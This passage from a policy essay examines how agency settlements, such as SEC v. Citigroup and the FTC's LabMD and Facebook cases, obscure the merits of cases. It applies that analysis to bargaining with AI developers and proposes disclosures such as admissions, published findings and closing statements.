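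*SEC v. Citigroup* (2014) shows how limited this review can be. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had accused Citigroup of misleading investors about a $1 billion fund of mortgage investments. The bank had helped choose some of the fund's investments and was betting against them. Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million without admitting anything. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the deal because he had no proven or admitted facts for judging whether it was fair.

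A federal appeals court overturned his decision in 2014. It held that a judge may not require the SEC to prove its allegations as a condition of approving a settlement. The judge should check that the decree is lawful and clear, that it resolves the claims in the complaint, and that it isn't the product of collusion or corruption. The judge should also check that the decree does not harm the public interest, but must largely defer to the SEC on that question.

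The ruling makes practical sense, because parties would have little reason to settle if they had to prove the case anyway. But it also means a judge's signature on a consent decree is not evidence that the allegations were true.

### Evidence from securities cases

To test whether merit determines settlements, researchers need to compare cases with similar stakes but different strengths. Alexander (1991), in *Do the Merits Matter?*, tried this with lawsuits by investors who had lost money on new shares. She looked at seventeen venture-backed computer companies that went public in the first half of 1983. Investors sued nine of them, and eight of the suits had settled when she wrote, most for about a quarter of the damages at stake. She presumed that the eight cases varied in strength and concluded that strength had little effect on the outcome.

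If that were generally true, settlements would be a poor guide to the law. *How the Merits Matter*, a later article on the same question, notes that Alexander's argument gave academic credibility to groups lobbying to change the law. Congress restricted such lawsuits in 1995.

Simon and Dato's *Legislating on a False Foundation* repeated the study in 1996 after correcting what they considered errors and omissions. The eleven settlements in their sample ranged from 2 percent to nearly 70 percent of the stakes, and only five fell between 20 and 30 percent. They also pointed to the suits over the collapse of Lincoln Savings, where the evidence was strong and investors recovered about $250 million of $288 million in damages.

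Simon and Dato worked for a law firm that represented investors, so they had a stake in the answer. The wide range of settlements they cite doesn't prove that merit caused the differences, because defendants' ability to pay varies too. But their criticism of the sample is hard to dispute. Eight suits against similar companies, filed over a single slump in one industry, can't establish how securities cases settle in general.

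Better evidence about company size comes from the SEC's cases against brokers. Gadinis (2009), in *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?*, collected every such case from 1998, 2005, 2006 and the first four months of 2007. He compared big firms, defined as those listed on a stock exchange, with smaller ones, controlling for the type of violation and the harm to investors. Big firms and their employees were more likely than smaller ones to face an administrative proceeding rather than a court case, and less likely to be banned from the industry.

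Shepherd Smith Edwards & Kantas, a law firm for investors, reported from an early version of the study that employees of large brokers had a 44 percent chance of facing a court case, compared with 73 percent for employees of smaller ones. In administrative cases, 5 percent of large-firm defendants received permanent bans, compared with 25 percent of small-firm defendants. *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* (Gadinis, 2012) reported that 40 percent of actions involving big brokers targeted the company but no individual, compared with 10 percent for smaller brokers.

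Big firms might have behaved better in ways the data didn't capture. Gadinis checked this by reading the cases about failing to supervise employees, and found the violations at big and small firms virtually indistinguishable. He measured harm by the profits that the SEC made defendants give up. This is a weakness because that amount is also negotiable in a settlement. But if big firms bargained it down, their violations were worse than the data suggest, and the true gap in treatment is wider.

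The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. Gadinis found some evidence that differences in the quality of lawyers did not explain it. He also found tentative signs that SEC officials were gentler with firms that might later employ them, which would be favoritism more than bargaining power. There are also more innocent explanations. Under securities law, a violation can automatically bar a bank from certain business unless the SEC grants a waiver, and critics have accused the SEC of granting waivers to large banks too readily. In Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018), the law professor J.W. Verret defended the waivers, asking why a whole company and its investors should suffer for the misconduct of a few individuals.

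Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found a related pattern in the SEC's cases against auditors. The SEC was less likely to impose harsher penalties on the largest audit firms. It also tended to name individual partners at those firms rather than the firms themselves, whereas with big brokers it had often charged the company and spared the individuals. Kedia and colleagues note that lenient enforcement is only one possible explanation.

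Large firms don't always have the stronger bargaining position. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *SEC Litigation Enforcement Should Give Firms Their Day in Court* argues that the threat of being barred from important business makes it extremely risky for corporations to fight, however good their defense. In the formula, f can be enormous for a bank as well. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports the opposite complaint from small brokers, whose executives have said for years that the industry's own regulator targets them because they lack the resources to fight back. Both groups have an interest in complaining, but both complaints are consistent with the formula.

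Cooperation also affects settlement terms. The SEC reported reducing or waiving penalties in fiscal year 2024 for companies, including some very large ones, that reported their own violations or otherwise helped investigators. Cornerstone Research found that the agency noted cooperation by 75 percent of the defendants in settled actions against public companies and their subsidiaries that year. Rewarding cooperation is sensible, but an outsider could easily mistake the lower penalty for a sign that the violation was minor.

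### LabMD and Facebook

The FTC's cases include an extreme example of each kind of defendant. LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. A file with information on about 9,300 patients became available on a file-sharing network, apparently because an employee had installed music-sharing software on a work computer. The FTC filed a complaint in 2013, and LabMD refused to settle.

LabMD stopped laboratory testing in early 2014, and its owner blamed the cost of the FTC's case. In 2015 an administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the complaint because the agency's lawyers hadn't shown that harm to patients was likely. The commissioners reversed that decision the next year. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out their order because it required LabMD to have reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do.

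LabMD won, but by then it had gone out of business. The court also never decided whether LabMD's security had been lawful, because it assumed for the sake of argument that it was unlawful.

The case shows why a small company might settle even with an excellent defense. Suppose a trial would cost the company 100, the harshest order the agency could win would also cost it 100, and the agency had only a 10 percent chance of winning. The company's expected loss from a trial would be 110, so it would be better off giving the agency everything it asked for.

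Facebook could afford to fight, and its 2012 privacy order contained no admission of wrongdoing. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018, IAPP (2018), an article published by an association of privacy professionals, doubted that the FTC could obtain a significant penalty from Facebook under the order. It described such orders as contracts whose every clause companies' lawyers word carefully to limit liability. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty the FTC had obtained until then. If specialists who had read the order misjudged the likely penalty so badly, other companies could hardly have inferred their own legal risk from the order.

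Even $5 billion says little about the strength of the FTC's case, because nobody knows what D was. The maximum penalty at the time was $42,530 per violation, and Cambridge Analytica may have obtained data on as many as 87 million users. If each user counted as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum was:

87 million × $42,530 ≈ $3.7 trillion

The $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay in its settlement with the FTC could be a small fraction of what the agency might have won in court, or more than a judge would have ordered. It was about a month of Facebook's revenue. In return, the FTC also released Facebook and its executives from other claims it knew about, a release that Commissioner Rohit Chopra criticized in a dissent.

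*Settling Data Protection Law* (Dishman, 2021) recounts that in the 2019 settlement Facebook also agreed to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and to have Mark Zuckerberg certify personally that the company was complying. Facebook stated that these changes went beyond anything American law required and that it hoped they would be "a model for the industry". The company had an obvious interest in presenting its punishment as leadership. Still, if Facebook was right, the settlement was an attempt to set a practical precedent using terms that didn't reflect the law.

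### Bargaining with frontier developers

The largest AI developers resemble Facebook more than LabMD. The FTC's annual budget was about $425 million in 2024, and a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in about that much every three days. Such a company can hire more lawyers than the agency could assign to the case, which raises the agency's costs and weakens the settlement terms.

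The developer also has better information. Fiss's point that the poorer party struggles to predict the outcome applies here to the government, because the company holds most of the evidence about how its model behaved in testing. California has already complained that OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas contained little that wasn't public. If the agency thinks its chance of winning is 40 percent when it is really 50, it will accept terms worth 30 that it should have refused.

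But large developers also have unusual reasons to avoid a trial. A company preparing to go public, as OpenAI reportedly is, may pay a great deal to remove a lawsuit from its list of risks. A trial would also expose internal messages about safety, which other plaintiffs could use. These costs belong in f, and they could easily exceed the legal fees. The terms of an AI settlement might therefore be harsh because the company plans to go public.

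States can increase their bargaining power by acting together, as the eight that sued OpenAI in October did. Suppose defending the separate suits raised OpenAI's costs from 20 to 60, while the states shared evidence and kept their combined costs to 15. If p stayed at 0.5 and the total stakes at 100, the settlement under an even split would rise from 55 to 72.5, without any new evidence that OpenAI had broken the law.

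Dishman found that when many states settle a case jointly, a few leading attorneys general usually negotiate for all of them, with little involvement from outsiders. Those officials answer only to voters in their own states, although the terms may change a company's conduct nationwide. States also borrow terms from FTC settlements, and the FTC can borrow terms from state settlements. A requirement could therefore appear in a dozen AI settlements and look like established law even though every copy came from one negotiation.

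Smaller developers are in a weaker position. Rytr, for example, accepted an order that later FTC commissioners concluded had no legal basis. A startup that depends on its next round of investment might agree within weeks to an audit of every model if its investors refused to commit money while the case was open. If the FTC then used that order as its template, other developers would face terms that the startup had accepted because it needed cash. Larger developers could afford to resist those terms, but other startups probably couldn't.

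The order in which the FTC settles its cases could therefore matter. If it settled first with a well-funded developer, the terms would be more likely to have survived serious legal objections, but they might also be too lenient, for the reasons Gadinis's findings suggest. Whichever developer settled first, the settlement would not show other companies what a court would require unless the FTC published more than the terms.

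### Disclosures that would make merit visible

The most obvious remedy is to require admissions. If a developer admitted that it had released two models without the audits it had advertised, competitors would know what it had done, whatever its reasons for settling.

The SEC has the most experience with this. From 1972 it settled only with defendants who agreed not to deny its allegations publicly, but it usually didn't require them to admit anything. In 2013, after criticism from judges including Rakoff, it began to require admissions in some cases. Goodwin's *SEC Ends Long-Standing No-Admit/No-Deny Policy* (2026) lists the kinds of cases the SEC had in mind, such as those where the conduct put investors at significant risk or where an admission would help investors decide whether to deal with the company. Cornerstone Research counted 34 defendants that made admissions in fiscal 2024, the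 most in any year in its database.

On 18 May 2026 the SEC dropped its ban on denials by settling defendants, as Newsfile's *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (2026) announced. Most federal agencies never had such a ban. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds 'No Deny' Settlement Policy* (2026) notes that the SEC can still demand admissions. The following month, it required factual admissions from brokers that had given it deficient trading data, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026).

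Letting companies deny the allegations is better than silencing them because the public hears both sides. But a guilty company can deny the allegations as easily as an innocent one, so a denial isn't strong evidence of innocence. The change also affects the negotiation. The title of Bloomberg Government's *SEC 'Gag Rule' Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) implies that the two sides could trade a defendant's silence for other terms.

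Requiring admissions in every case would go too far, because an admission can help customers and investors sue. In the large company example, the settlement range was 30 points wide. If an admission would cost the company over 30 points more than it expected to lose from a trial, no terms would suit both sides and the case would go to court. Courts would then clarify the law more often, but an agency with a fixed budget would bring fewer cases. Narrow factual admissions, like those about trading data, are a better compromise. A developer could admit that it had skipped an audit without admitting that this was illegal.

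Agencies could also publish findings of fact. Fiss warned that findings the parties write together are as much a product of bargaining as the rest of the deal. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing a summary of its main evidence with the company's response, and marking which facts are disputed. For a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the summary might include when staff first noticed suspicious activity, who decided to continue testing, and what barriers were in place. Other developers could then compare their own precautions with the facts, even if they disagreed with the agency about the law. The agency would have to leave out details that could help someone repeat the attack.

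The reasons for closing investigations would be just as useful, because they would show what the agency considers acceptable. The FTC's closing letters often leave the reason unclear. They could include a short, standard statement of whether the conduct appeared lawful, the evidence was insufficient, or the agency lacked the resources to continue. If the FTC investigated five developers over their audit claims, settled with two and closed the other three cases, the industry could learn from those statements whether the three had done better or had merely been harder to sue. The agency could withhold the names of companies whose investigations weren't public.

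An order could also label each of its terms as a correction of the alleged violation, a fencing-in term that deliberately goes further, or something the company offered that a court might never have ordered. A competitor reading Facebook's 2019 order would have learned a lot from knowing which of these the privacy committee was. Gadinis proposed a simpler disclosure, in which the SEC would name the officials who negotiate its administrative settlements, as court records already name those who argue its cases. Researchers could then check whether officials had been lenient with their future employers.

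The public should also be able to see what happens after a settlement. The IAPP article pointed out that the privacy assessments under FTC orders are much weaker than audits, because the assessor measures a company against standards the company sets for itself. The public can usually see only heavily redacted copies. The article proposed publishing the assessments by default and requiring companies to explain how they are complying. The same disclosures from an AI developer would show whether an order had changed its testing or only confirmed what it was already doing.

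Neither side has much reason to volunteer any of this. The company wants to limit its exposure to other lawsuits, and the agency doesn't want to reveal the weaknesses in its case. The IAPP article also found no evidence that the FTC had ever changed a privacy settlement in response to public comments. The disclosures would therefore have to be a standing policy for every settlement, so that companies couldn't bargain them away. The FTC's commissioners could adopt much of this policy without Congress, but their successors could drop it just as easily.
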